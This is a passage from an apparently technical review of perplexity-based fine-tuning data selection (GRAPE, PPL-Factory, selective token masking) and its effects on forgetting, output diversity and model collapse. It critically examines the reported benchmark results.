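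The source of the answers could explain part of the result. Random answers did better than the original fine-tuning answers, so the preference data probably contained better writing. If the target models also gave that writing higher probability, GRAPE would have gained simply by choosing the better source. Another test avoids this problem by sampling ten answers per instruction from one model, Qwen2.5-72B. Mistral-7B won 33.1% of its AlpacaEval comparisons after training on GRAPE's choices, against 24.3% after training on an existing dataset of Qwen2.5-72B's answers. Correcting for the judge's preference for long answers changed the scores to 28.1% and 25.8%. The gain fell from 8.8 points to 2.3, which suggests that much of it came from longer answers.

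The higher average in the main test also includes a small loss. Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.5 with GRAPE on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, and 65.9 with the full Tulu 3 set. Its coding score was higher with GRAPE, at 19.4 compared with 7.8 for the full set.

### What GRAPE protects and what it may narrow

GRAPE keeps every instruction in the pool, including those on rare subjects. In the reasoning experiment, filtering solutions by their final results also kept GRAPE from choosing a fluent but wrong solution over a correct one. The Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 test had no such filter, and it had already left out much of the original data by requiring two answers per instruction. That requirement doesn't depend on perplexity, but it could still remove unusual prompts, including safety prompts, if fewer datasets contain them.

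The method can reduce the variety of styles and problem-solving approaches in the training set. Suppose each maths problem has two correct solutions, one using algebra and one using a diagram, and the target model assigns the algebraic solution a higher probability for 80% of the problems. Keeping only the more likely solution to each problem changes the mix from 50% algebra to 80%, which reduces the entropy of the choice of approach from 1 bit to 0.72 bits. If the algebraic solution were more likely for every problem, the training set would contain no diagram solutions, even though all its answers would still be correct.

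However, narrowing is not certain. The target model may assign the highest probability to different styles for different prompts, which could preserve diversity across prompts. GRAPE's selected answers might also be more varied than a single teacher's, since they can come from six models. A loss of variety seems most likely in the comparison with the random set.

The preprint, including its appendices, reports no measure of output diversity such as self-BLEU or distinct n-grams. Its benchmarks check whether a final answer is correct, whether a program runs properly or whether a judge prefers one answer to another. AlpacaEval looks at each prompt separately, so a model could use the same opening, layout and closing offer of help every time and still win. A model can also get full marks on a maths benchmark after losing all but one way of solving each problem. In a related experiment, models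 learned from answers written by a fine-tuned copy of themselves and did poorly. Zhang and colleagues blame reduced diversity, but they didn't measure it there either.

### Why perplexity may be a poor measure of familiarity

GRAPE assumes that an answer with low perplexity resembles what the model would write. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, dispute this. They define a model's familiarity with an answer a as its average similarity in meaning to the answers the model might give:

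F(a) = Σ s(y, a) × P(y)

Here P(y) is the probability that the model writes the answer y, and s(y, a) measures how similar y and a are in meaning. If s is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, F(a) is the probability of a, from which perplexity is calculated. An answer's perplexity therefore doesn't include the probability that the model would say the same thing in other words.

Choosing the most likely answer can favour stock phrases. Suppose a model gives advice A 95% of the time, spread evenly over 1,000 wordings, and advice B 5% of the time, always in the same words. Each wording of A then has a probability of 0.095%, while the single wording of B has a probability of 5%. If all the wordings are the same length, B has a lower perplexity than any version of A, even though the model rarely gives that advice.

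Ren and colleagues found that padded answers had lower perplexity than direct ones. On PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks, Mistral-7B assigned a perplexity of 4.5 to deliberately redundant answers and 6.3 to direct answers from GPT-4o. Yet the model was unlikely to write the redundant answers itself. Padding is easy to predict once it has begun, so averaging over all the tokens hides the few improbable ones at the start. The same effect may explain why GRAPE's win rate rose so much more before the correction for length than after it.

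They use their alternative, self-aligned perplexity, to choose a strategy for generating answers rather than to choose individual answers. One strategy might be to have Claude 3.5 answer directly, and another to have GPT-4o reason step by step. The target model first writes its own answers to about 50 training questions. To score a candidate answer to one question, they put the target model's answer to a different question in the prompt, as an example of style, and then compute the candidate's perplexity. The example comes from a different question so that the model can't copy the solution. They then generate the whole training set with the strategy whose answers have the lowest average score.

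The example in the prompt changes which kind of answer has the lower perplexity. On ECQA, a commonsense benchmark, perplexity without the example was 4.9 for redundant answers and 5.6 for direct ones. With a direct answer as the example, it was 5.6 for redundant answers and 4.8 for direct ones.

Ren and colleagues tested the method on three target models and a range of reasoning tasks, with up to 1,000 training examples per task. Its accuracy averaged 64.19%, compared with 62.97% for the average strategy and about 63.5% for always using Claude. Its advantage over the average strategy grew from 1.3 to 3.5 points as they restricted the comparison to tasks where extra training data helped most. The choice of strategy can matter a lot on such tasks. On API-Bank, which tests the use of software tools, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.7% after training on Claude's answers and 33.9% after training on one set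 of GPT-4o answers.

They also tried training on 100 examples from each strategy and choosing the one that worked best. On tasks where more data improved accuracy by over 2%, this averaged 63.8% and 64.8% under two training settings, against 65.2% for self-aligned perplexity. But self-aligned perplexity had a rank correlation of only 0.416 with actual results, and this fell as low as 0.077 for one model with 10 questions instead of 50. The published version, *Efficiently Selecting Response Generation Strategies for Synthetic Data Construction by Self-Aligned Perplexity* (November 2025), also emphasises cases where strategies lead to very different results.

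Self-aligned perplexity is a better guide to what a model would write, but it could narrow the data more than GRAPE does. It is used to pick one strategy for generating all of a task's answers, and Ren and colleagues report that each strategy has a consistent style. GRAPE can choose a different source for each prompt.

### Choosing whole examples under different budgets

*PPL-Factory*, published in July 2026, selects whole examples, so it can remove questions as well as answers. Its rule depends on how much data the developer can train on. For a large amount, it keeps easy, low-perplexity examples. For a smaller amount, it selects from the middle of the perplexity ranking, and for a very small amount, it picks at random from a middle band to preserve coverage.

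The evidence for easy examples comes from fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. Keeping the easiest examples gave the lowest perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text when 60–90% of the data remained. Keeping the easiest 90% removes only the hardest 10%, which may be mostly noise. This is much milder selection than training on the most predictable half of a mixed web corpus.

The framework describes the ideal selection with a formula:

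Q(s) ∝ P(s) × exp(u(s)/λ)

P(s) is the share of examples in the full dataset with score s, Q(s) is the share in the selected data, and u(s) is the usefulness of examples with that score. The formula comes from maximising usefulness minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the selected data departs from the original distribution. A larger λ therefore keeps the selection closer to that distribution.

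That penalty protects rare examples only weakly. If a selection drops the hardest 5% of the data and keeps the rest in proportion, the divergence is ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05. Dropping half gives 0.69. The formula also depends only on the distribution of scores, so a selection could match that distribution perfectly and still omit a whole subject. In practice the developers chose the cutoffs by hand and did not estimate u or λ.

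For maths problems with a budget of 20% or less, *PPL-Factory* selects at random from a pool twice the size of the final selection. At a 10% budget, the pool is the middle 20% of the ranking, so the other 80% of the examples can't be selected. At 1%, the pool is only 2% of the examples. The argument that this preserves coverage is plausible when the alternative is an even narrower rule, but *PPL-Factory* reports no measure of which subjects or solution methods remain.

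Its main ablation fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and varied which part of each answer was used to compute the score. The combined score gives the reasoning twice the weight of the final answer.

| Score used for selection | 30% of data | 20% of data | 10% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random) | 36.62 | 36.16 | 35.94 |
| Whole answer | 36.47 | 36.39 | 35.25 |
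| Reasoning only | 38.97 | 35.48 | 36.01 |
| Final answer only | 38.67 | 34.34 | 34.72 |
| Combined | 39.42 | 36.92 | 36.32 |

Selecting by perplexity over the whole answer was no better than random selection overall. The combined score came first at every budget, but at 10% it beat random selection by 0.38 points, about five of the 1,319 test questions. *PPL-Factory* gives two results for the 8-billion-parameter model on GSM8K at a 10% budget, 67.25 in one comparison and 70.24 in another. That difference is larger than many gaps between methods.

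### Selecting difficult examples instead

Other methods keep the examples that are hard for the model, on the reasoning that it gains little from an answer it could already predict. The instruction-following difficulty score was designed to find these hard examples. It divides an answer's perplexity after the prompt by its perplexity without the prompt. As Ren and colleagues describe, Li and colleagues (2024) used the score to pick a small set of challenging examples from a larger dataset.

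This usually doesn't conflict with GRAPE, because developers use difficulty scores to choose which instructions to train on and GRAPE to choose an answer for each instruction in a fixed set. A developer could do both by selecting hard problems and then the most familiar correct solution to each. Zhang and colleagues also make this distinction, and their low scores for improbable answers show only that answers shouldn't be unfamiliar when the instructions stay the same.

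Selecting for difficulty doesn't necessarily remove stock answers, either. Suppose a chat-trained scoring model gives a helpful, specific answer a perplexity of 12 without the prompt and 4 with it, a ratio of 0.33. A stock refusal might have a perplexity of 3 without the prompt and 2.9 with it, a ratio of 0.97. Selecting the highest ratios would keep the refusal, and so would selecting the lowest perplexities. Finding templates would require a separate check.

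Selecting difficult, high-perplexity examples also had mixed results in the *PPL-Factory* experiments. With 10% of the GSM8K data, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 58.76 after training on the highest-perplexity examples and 64.67 after training on random ones. With 10% of MATH, a set of competition problems, all three models scored within 1.2 points of their random-selection results when trained on high-perplexity examples.

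### Whether varied data gives better results

Benchmark scores may not show developers when selection has narrowed their data, because the evidence that varied data improves scores is mixed. Wang and colleagues, whose measure of dataset volume appeared earlier, found that models trained on more diverse datasets tended to follow instructions better. But S2L, which groups examples by how their error changes during training and samples equally from each group, did worse than GRAPE on all three models in the Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 test, and worse than random selection on two of them.

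*PPL-Factory* includes a similar comparison with CCS, a method meant to cover the data evenly. On GSM8K with the 8-billion-parameter model, CCS scored 2.6 points higher than random selection at a 1% budget, 0.5 points lower at 5%, and 3.1 points higher at 10%.

Ren and colleagues tested variety among answers more directly by mixing answers from several strategies. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and its headings give the number of training examples. DROP tests reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage.

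| Model and task | Best single strategy (1,000) | Good strategies mixed (1,000) | Good strategies mixed (3,000) | All six mixed (6,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DROP | 74.3 | 74.4 | 77.0 | 74.0 |
| Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | 67.5 | 68.6 | 73.1 | 73.8 |
| Mistral-7B, API-Bank | 55.9 | 53.5 | 55.5 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3, DROP | 80.5 | 80.4 | 81.2 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3, HellaSwag | 71.8 | 72.8 | 74.5 | 73.8 |
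| Llama 3, API-Bank | 54.7 | 49.0 | 52.7 | 49.0 |

With 1,000 examples in each case, mixing the top three strategies made almost no difference on DROP, raised the HellaSwag score by about one point, and lowered the API-Bank score. API-Bank tests tool calls, which need an exact format, so consistency may matter more there. The larger mixtures did better on HellaSwag, but they also contained more data.

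Ren and colleagues use Llama 3's API-Bank result to argue that a developer should choose a strategy even when budget isn't a constraint. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B on the same task suggest the opposite, since all six strategies together reached 58.4% and the best single one reached 46.1%. A developer who relied on these scores would therefore keep varied answers for Qwen2.5-7B and discard them for Llama 3. The scores don't measure whether either model can still answer in more than one way.

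## Training on a model's own answers and skipping surprising tokens

GRAPE raised benchmark scores, but nobody checked whether it made models repeat themselves. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) ran a small test for repetition with a related method, which skips surprising tokens during fine-tuning. The paper is mainly about *forgetting*, the loss of ability on tasks outside the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning made a model's answers to the same question much more alike, and skipping the surprising tokens made almost no difference.

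### Two sources of unsurprising data

Wu and colleagues started from models that already follow instructions, mainly Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B. They trained each on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with 374 training examples, or on the MATH competition problems. Both datasets come with human-written answers.

Wu and colleagues' first source of low-perplexity data is the model being trained. It writes 32 answers to each training problem, and a program discards those that fail the problem's tests or reach the wrong result. From the remaining answers to each problem, the researchers keep the one with the lowest perplexity.

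The second source is the human answers with some tokens masked, a method they call selective token masking. Before training, they run the model once over each answer and record the probability of every token. They then mask every token with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 0.4), so that the token serves only as context. This threshold masked roughly 20 to 24% of the tokens.

They also had the model rewrite the human answers in its own words. Average perplexities under Llama 3 8B Instruct were:

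| Answers | MBPP | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.83 | 2.45 |
| Human, reworded by the model | 1.69 | 2.11 |
| The model's own | 1.16 | 1.34 |

A perplexity of 4.83 corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.21, and a perplexity of 1.16 corresponds to 0.86. Perplexity also varied far less among the model's own answers, with a variance of 0.01 on MBPP, compared with 7.04 for the human answers.

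Only masking surprising tokens keeps every question. Llama produced usable answers for 213 of the 374 MBPP problems, so its self-written training set left out the other 43%, presumably the hardest for it. Unlike GRAPE, training on the model's own correct answers leaves out whatever the model can't yet do.

### How much the models forgot

Wu and colleagues measured forgetting on four tasks outside the training data: the GSM8K maths problems, a set of school science questions called ARC-Challenge, a test of writing database queries called BIRD, and whichever of MBPP and MATH the model hadn't trained on. For each task they computed

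(score after training − score before) / score before

and averaged the results. The target task has its own figure, computed in the same way.

| Model and training task | Tested on | Human answers | Human answers, masked | Own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MBPP | Other tasks | −34.7% | −0.2% | +3.1% |
| | Target task | −2.2% | +3.2% | +1.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | Other tasks | −14.1% | −0.3% | +0.3% |
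| | Target task | −17.8% | +6.4% | +9.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | Other tasks | −38.2% | +0.4% | −8.1% |
| | Target task | −21.8% | 0.0% | +5.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MATH | Other tasks | −36.7% | −2.9% | −1.7% |
| | Target task | −22.8% | +7.8% | +9.1% |

Both kinds of low-perplexity data did much better than unmasked human answers. But fine-tuning on the unmasked answers also made the models worse at the task they were training on, which suggests that its settings were poor. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 2 × 10⁻⁵. When Wu and colleagues lowered it to 10⁻⁷ for Llama on MBPP, forgetting fell from 34.7% to 1.6% and the target score rose by 1.3%. Masking at the higher rate raised the target score by 3.2%, but that is a difference of only about four of the 378 test problems.

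Some of the measured forgetting may be a change in answer format. Over half of Llama's average loss after MBPP training came from GSM8K, where its score fell from 72.6% to 18.5%. GSM8K's scoring program looks for a number after a particular marker, so a model that solves the problem but leaves out the marker gets no credit. A third model, Mistral 7B, fell from 31.7% to 0% on GSM8K after training on MATH, and a change in format explains that more easily than a complete loss of arithmetic.

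Ordinary fine-tuning on MBPP did not lower every model's average performance on the other tasks. Gemma 2 9B improved on them by an average of 4.7%, more than the 2.6% it gained with masking. Mistral's average gain, calculated from its scores, was about 5%, despite a large loss on MATH.

### Why unsurprising data changes a model less

Surprising tokens have a larger effect on a model's weights during training. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, that token adds −log p to the training error. The derivative of this error with respect to the token's raw score, which the model converts into a probability, is p − 1. The size of the derivative is therefore 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and 0.99 for one with probability 0.01. Masking every token with a probability below 0.4 removes all the derivatives larger than 0.6 in size.

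The measured weight changes mostly fit this account. Wu and colleagues trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a compact set of adjustments to them. The size of the adjustment after MBPP training was:

| Model | Human answers | Reworded | Own answers | Human answers, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 17.75 | 7.31 | 6.53 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.69 | 5.78 | 4.03 | 0.45 |

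The size of the weight change can't be the whole explanation, though. Gemma's weights moved slightly further when it trained on the reworded answers than on the human ones, yet it forgot 3.2% with the reworded answers and 38.2% with the human ones. When Wu and colleagues used standard techniques to limit Llama's weight change on human answers to 0.54, about the same as with masking, it still forgot 11.2%.

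They also tested an alternative to masking, training Llama on every token of the human answers with a penalty for departing from its original predictions. Llama forgot only 0.2% and gained 2.2% on the target task, nearly as good a result as masking.

### Whether the benefit depends on perplexity

If low perplexity protects the model, masking tokens other than the high-perplexity ones should not help. To test this, Wu and colleagues trained models on MBPP, masking a random quarter of the tokens in one case and the quarter with the lowest perplexity in another.

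| Tokens masked | Gemma 2 2B, other tasks | Gemma 2 2B, target | Llama 3 8B, other tasks | Llama 3 8B, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −38.2% | −21.8% | −34.7% | −2.2% |
| Most surprising | +0.4% | 0.0% | −0.2% | +3.2% |
| Random | −8.6% | −15.6% | −40.4% | −9.8% |
| Least surprising | −7.9% | −18.7% | −33.0% | −14.7% |

On Gemma, random masking produced about three quarters of the reduction in forgetting, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on perplexity. Masking the least surprising tokens worked just as well, even though it makes the remaining training data more surprising on average. On Llama, neither alternative really helped. Gemma's ordinary run may have gone badly in a way that almost any change would have avoided. The paper gives three different figures for that run's effect on the target task, from −15.5% to −25.2%, which suggests the results vary a lot.

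Masking the surprising tokens still worked best on both models and both measures. Results with a milder threshold also support the role of perplexity. Raising the threshold to 1,000 masked only tokens with a probability below 0.001, which were 6.3% of the total, and reduced Gemma's forgetting to 2.9%. This was less forgetting than when four times as many tokens were masked at random, but Gemma's target score fell by 11.4%. Llama's results at such mild thresholds differ between tables, so they can't confirm this finding.

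A test with wrong answers supports the same conclusion. Wu and colleagues trained Llama only on its own failed MBPP answers. Its MBPP score fell from 59.3% to 56.1%, but its scores on GSM8K (77.0%) and the science questions (80.2%) were slightly above the original model's. These wrong answers, which were in a style familiar to the model, harmed its other skills less than correct answers in an unfamiliar style did.

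### Lower-perplexity answers from reinforcement learning

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, found the same link between perplexity and forgetting in a different setting. They used reinforcement learning to teach two image-reading models to reassemble pictures cut into nine tiles, a task on which both initially scored zero. In this method, a model writes its own answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They then used correct answers from the trained models as ordinary fine-tuning data for fresh copies of the original models.

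For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies on reasoning that GPT-4o wrote after being given the correct solution. These answers mostly had higher perplexity under the original models. The 7-billion-parameter model learned the puzzles about equally well from both sources, scoring 81% with the reinforcement-learning answers and 78% with GPT-4o's. But its score on a skill it already had, finding the object that a phrase describes, fell from 90.0% to 81.4% after training on the reinforcement-learning answers and to 52.5% after training on GPT-4o's.

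A text-only experiment on maths gave a similar result. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 80.6% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. It scored 80.0% after training on the reinforcement-learning answers and 64.4% after training on GPT-4o's. Training on the reinforcement-learning answers also led to a higher score on the new maths problems, 53.4% compared with 45.0% for GPT-4o's.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. Let u be a new training example, v something the model already knows, and η the learning rate. One small training step on u changes the log-probability of v by approximately

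η × ∇log p(v) · ∇log p(u)

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the model's weights. Swapping u and v leaves the product unchanged, so if learning v once made u more likely, learning u now should make v more likely. They take low perplexity as a sign that earlier training did push u upwards. That last step is weaker than the algebra, because a text can be likely for reasons that have nothing to do with the particular skill one wants to protect.

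The answers don't have to come from a model that has mastered the task. In one variant, Zhang, Dong and colleagues stopped reinforcement learning while accuracy on the puzzles was still below 5%, took the model's reasoning and attached the correct solutions. This protected older skills about as well. In the main puzzle experiment, though, their filter for correct answers kept only about 65% of the training examples, so it had the same drawback as Wu and colleagues' filter. Zhang, Dong and colleagues compared accuracy and forgetting but didn't test whether the models' answers became more alike.

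### Refusals of plainly harmful requests

Wu and colleagues also checked whether training on code weakened safety behaviour, using GPT-4.1 to judge responses to AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful instructions. Gemma 2 2B refused 98.5% of the requests before fine-tuning, 98.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 98.7% after fine-tuning with masking, differences of one or two prompts.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can forget a great deal about maths and science without losing its refusals. However, the forgetting reported alongside their refusal rates is below 2%, so the models tested for refusals were probably trained at a very low learning rate. It remains unclear whether refusals survive the heavier training used for the main results.

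AdvBench also reveals little about how a model handles unusual situations. Its requests are openly harmful, and a model that refused every prompt would score 100%. If someone asks for help with a spreadsheet and mentions having just taken too many tablets, the right response is urgent, specific advice. A model could lose that behaviour completely without its AdvBench score changing.

### The self-BLEU test

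To test diversity, Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on MBPP with and without masking. They gave each version 100 MATH questions, sampled four answers to each and calculated self-BLEU on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Self-BLEU | Accuracy | Change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.5 ± 13 | 44.75% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 40.3 ± 19 | 56.5% | −1.6% |
| Fine-tuning with masking | 40.8 ± 17 | 58.25% | +1.4% |

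Fine-tuning on a few hundred Python problems roughly doubled the word overlap between answers to maths questions. Masking surprising tokens during training added another half a point. If the reported spreads are standard deviations across the 100 questions, which seems likely, each average has a standard error of between 1.3 and 1.9 points. The rise after ordinary fine-tuning is then more than eight standard errors, so the choice of questions is very unlikely to explain it. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, masking could plausibly have changed the overlap by anything from a 4.5-point fall to a 5.5-point rise. Masking therefore didn't cause another large loss of variety in this test, but it could have caused a small one.

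Accuracy on the same questions rose by about 12 points or more, so a developer who looked only at the score would have seen only an improvement. Some of the extra overlap may come from that improvement, since four correct solutions to a problem probably share more wording than four failed attempts. Comparing only questions on which the models were equally accurate would help separate the two effects, but Wu and colleagues don't report that comparison.

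The low learning rate limits what this result can show more than the spreads do. Both trained versions used 10⁻⁷, which is 200 times lower than the rate used for the main forgetting results. At 10⁻⁷, ordinary fine-tuning caused only 1.6% forgetting, so masking had little to prevent. The benefit of masking and its effect on diversity were thus measured under different training conditions. At the higher rate, ordinary fine-tuning might reduce diversity much more than masking does, or masking might have a drawback of its own.

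The test also measures diversity only among answers to the same prompt, so it could miss a template repeated across prompts. Word overlap is a rough measure of diversity in maths. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) warns that superficial changes, such as different variable names, can make maths problems look more diverse than they are. Similarly, two solutions that differ only in their variable names would have a lower self-BLEU than two identical ones, even though they use the same method.

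### Whether skipping surprising tokens could preserve variety

Masking could plausibly help diversity. Jia Zhang, Yao Liu and colleagues (2025), in *D3*, a method for choosing instruction data, point out that a token can be hard to predict either because many continuations are valid at that position or because the model is confident in a wrong one. They argue that fine-tuning should concentrate on correcting the confident mistakes. Training a model on a small dataset to reproduce one of many valid continuations risks overfitting and a loss of variety.

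Their score for a token multiplies a measure of surprise by a measure of certainty:

score = σ(L) × max(1 − H / (log V)^β, 0)

L is the token's negative log-probability, σ maps it to the range from 0 to 1, H is the entropy of the model's prediction at that position, V is the vocabulary size and β is a tuning constant. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.01 in two places, so its perplexity is 100 in both. In the first place, the model spreads its prediction evenly over 100 tokens, and in the second it gives one wrong token a probability of 0.99. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and the tuning constants set to 1, the correct token scores about 0.54 in the first place and about 0.98 in the second.

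Selective token masking skips both tokens. By this argument, skipping the first helps preserve variety, but skipping the second stops training from correcting a mistake in the model. The mask is fixed before training begins, so a technical term to which the model wrongly assigns a low probability stays masked in every pass through the data. The forgetting tests wouldn't detect this problem, because they measure abilities the model already had.

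*D3* shows that high perplexity alone is a poor criterion for choosing training data. A model trained on the 5% of the Alpaca instruction dataset with the highest perplexity had a winning score of 0.19, where 1 means parity with a model trained on the full dataset. A random 5% scored 0.97, and the *D3* selection scored 1.27. These experiments compare answer quality, so they don't test the claim about output diversity.

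*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. It masks tokens where the model's prediction has high entropy or has moved far from the original model's. It reports pass@32, the share of problems for which at least one of 32 sampled answers is correct. A model needs some useful variety to do well on this measure. After training on 3,000 worked maths answers, Qwen3-4B's pass@32 averaged 63.3% across four competition sets with ordinary fine-tuning and 68.4% with masking. Its average accuracy on single answers was nearly the same with both methods, at 41.0% and 41.7% respectively.

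The gain is encouraging, but about two thirds of it comes from one contest, where it amounts to roughly four problems out of 30. Liu and colleagues also add two terms to the training error that directly reward high entropy and closeness to the original model on the masked tokens, and either term could account for the improvement.

A newer proposal takes the opposite approach. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, confirm across several model families that fine-tuning narrows what models write. They attribute this partly to forgetting and partly to the neglect of patterns that are rare in the fine-tuning data. Their remedy gives surprising tokens more weight, using a factor from an older technique called focal loss:

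g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γ × p × (1 − p)^(γ−1) × log p

Here p is the probability of the correct token, and γ controls how strongly the method favours surprising tokens. The weights below use γ = 1.

| Probability of the correct token | Ordinary training | Selective token masking | Focal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1.13 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 1.04 |

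Klypa and Cherednichenko report more varied outputs of similar quality. Their method also keeps the model from becoming overconfident, which should itself help preserve diversity, so it's unclear how much the extra weight on surprising tokens contributed. Still, the result makes it hard to claim that models must skip such tokens to stay varied. As a compromise, *SED-SFT* (2026) trains on every token and discourages high confidence only where several next tokens are plausible.

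### What training on its own answers may do to a model

Wu and colleagues didn't run the self-BLEU test on the model trained on its own answers. That is the more worrying case, because those answers had a perplexity of 1.16 and the selection favours the most typical of them.

As with GRAPE, selection could remove all the diagram solutions from a set of maths answers, but here sampling makes the answers less varied first. Wu and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely. If a model used algebra 70% of the time and the temperature acted directly on the choice of method, algebra's share would rise to 77%. If algebraic solutions also always had lower perplexity than diagram solutions, keeping the lowest-perplexity answer out of 32 would select algebra almost every time.

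Related experiments suggest that this narrowing happens. In on-policy self-distillation, one model acts as both student and teacher. The student writes an answer, and the teacher scores it token by token after seeing a correct answer or other feedback. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) tests a version in which the correct answer comes from the model itself. On a path-finding task and science questions, the models performed on average as well as or better than those trained with reinforcement learning, but they used fewer distinct strategies and failed on unfamiliar problems that needed several.

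*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these methods, cites figures for Qwen3-8B that show how an average can hide the loss. Self-distillation raised accuracy on single answers from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model became more reliable on some problems it could already solve and stopped solving others. Its token entropy was higher than that of a model trained with reinforcement learning, even though the latter had more functional diversity, so token entropy alone would have ranked the two models' diversity in the wrong order.

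How much variety a model loses depends on the training method. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) found that self-distillation kept entropy stable under its default settings but collapsed under others, though it ran each setting only once. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), Qwen3-4B gave more varied answers when training skipped the valid opening of a response and focused on a limited part of it than when training covered the whole response. That method selects tokens by where an answer goes wrong, whereas Wu and colleagues select them by perplexity.

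In these self-distillation experiments, the model keeps writing new answers as it changes, while Wu and colleagues trained once on a fixed set of answers. Training once on a fixed set may reduce the diversity of a model's answers less, but confirming this would require a diversity test on the model trained that way.

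## Repeated training on text that models wrote

A small loss of variety can grow if each new model is trained on the previous model's output. In an earlier example, a filter only loosely related to rarity cut a rare style from one answer in 20 to about one in 35. If each new model exactly reproduces the proportions in its training data, and the developer filters its output in the same way, the style falls to about one answer in 460 after five rounds.

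When models get worse over repeated rounds of training on text that models wrote, researchers call it *model collapse*. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues gave the best-known account in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024). In what they call early collapse, a model loses information about rare events in the original data, known as its tails. In late collapse, the model's output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

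### The original experiment

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write 64 tokens to follow each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next model trained on that dataset and wrote another, and so on for nine generations.

Training on the real articles lowered the model's test perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations trained only on generated text. It rose only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, although those models trained for twice as many epochs.

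The researchers scored each generation's text with the first model. Over the generations, more and more of the text had low perplexity, but a long tail of very improbable text also appeared, including mistakes that the first model would hardly ever have made. For example, after a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers didn't count rare facts or subjects, so they based their claim that rare content disappears on these perplexity scores and a mathematical argument.

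### Rare items missed by chance

The mathematical argument concerns sampling. If a kind of text has probability q and the next dataset contains M samples, the chance that none of them is of that kind is

(1 − q)^M

If a kind of text makes up one sample in 1,000, a dataset of 1,000 samples has a 37% chance of containing none of it. A model that copies that dataset's proportions exactly can then never produce it again. The chance of losing it rises to about 73% after five rounds of sampling and training, and 84% after ten. Shumailov and colleagues prove that if this continues without new data, only one kind of text eventually remains.

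The proof assumes that each model learns the frequencies in its data perfectly. Real language models give some probability to text they haven't seen, so a rare kind may come back. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) allows for this by considering the probability that a rare group's coverage falls below a set fraction of its original level, rather than to zero.

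Random sampling alone doesn't favour common text, because the rare kind still makes up one sample in 1,000 on average. A larger dataset makes the rare kind less likely to disappear. With 10,000 samples, the chance that the first round contains none of it is about 0.005%.

### Likely items chosen on purpose

Drawing more samples does not prevent the loss of variety if the developer deliberately keeps the likely ones. Suppose a model's outputs are numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve). Each round, the developer keeps the most likely half of the samples, which is the half nearest the middle, and fits a new normal curve to them. The standard deviation then shrinks to about 0.38 times its previous value every round.

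| Round | Likely half only | Likely half mixed equally with fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.73 |

In the last column, half of each round's data comes from the original distribution without any selection. The variance v (the square of the standard deviation) then settles where

v = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.143 × v

which gives a variance of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.73.

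With 1,000 samples a round, chance alone would typically take nearly 2,000 rounds to narrow the curve as much as one round of selection does.

Fresh data stops the narrowing but doesn't bring back all the rare values. Numbers more than 2 away from the middle make up 4.6% of the original distribution but only 0.6% of the distribution that training settles into. Part of that loss comes from fitting a bell curve to mixed data. Such numbers from the fresh half make up 2.3% of the training data, and a more flexible model could learn to reproduce that share.

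Developers can select likely text without a filter, through the way they generate it. *ForTIFAI* (2025), a paper on preventing collapse, points out that common generation methods favour high-probability sequences, so the output would over-represent typical text even if the model matched its data perfectly. Shumailov and colleagues used one of these methods, beam search, which follows several promising continuations at once and returns a highly probable one. Their language experiment therefore can't separate the effects of chance and selection.

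### Diversity over six rounds

Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, measured variety directly. They fine-tuned OPT-350M on human-written news summaries, scientific abstracts or stories, had it write a new dataset of the same size, and trained a fresh copy of OPT-350M on that dataset alone. They repeated this until they had six models for each task.

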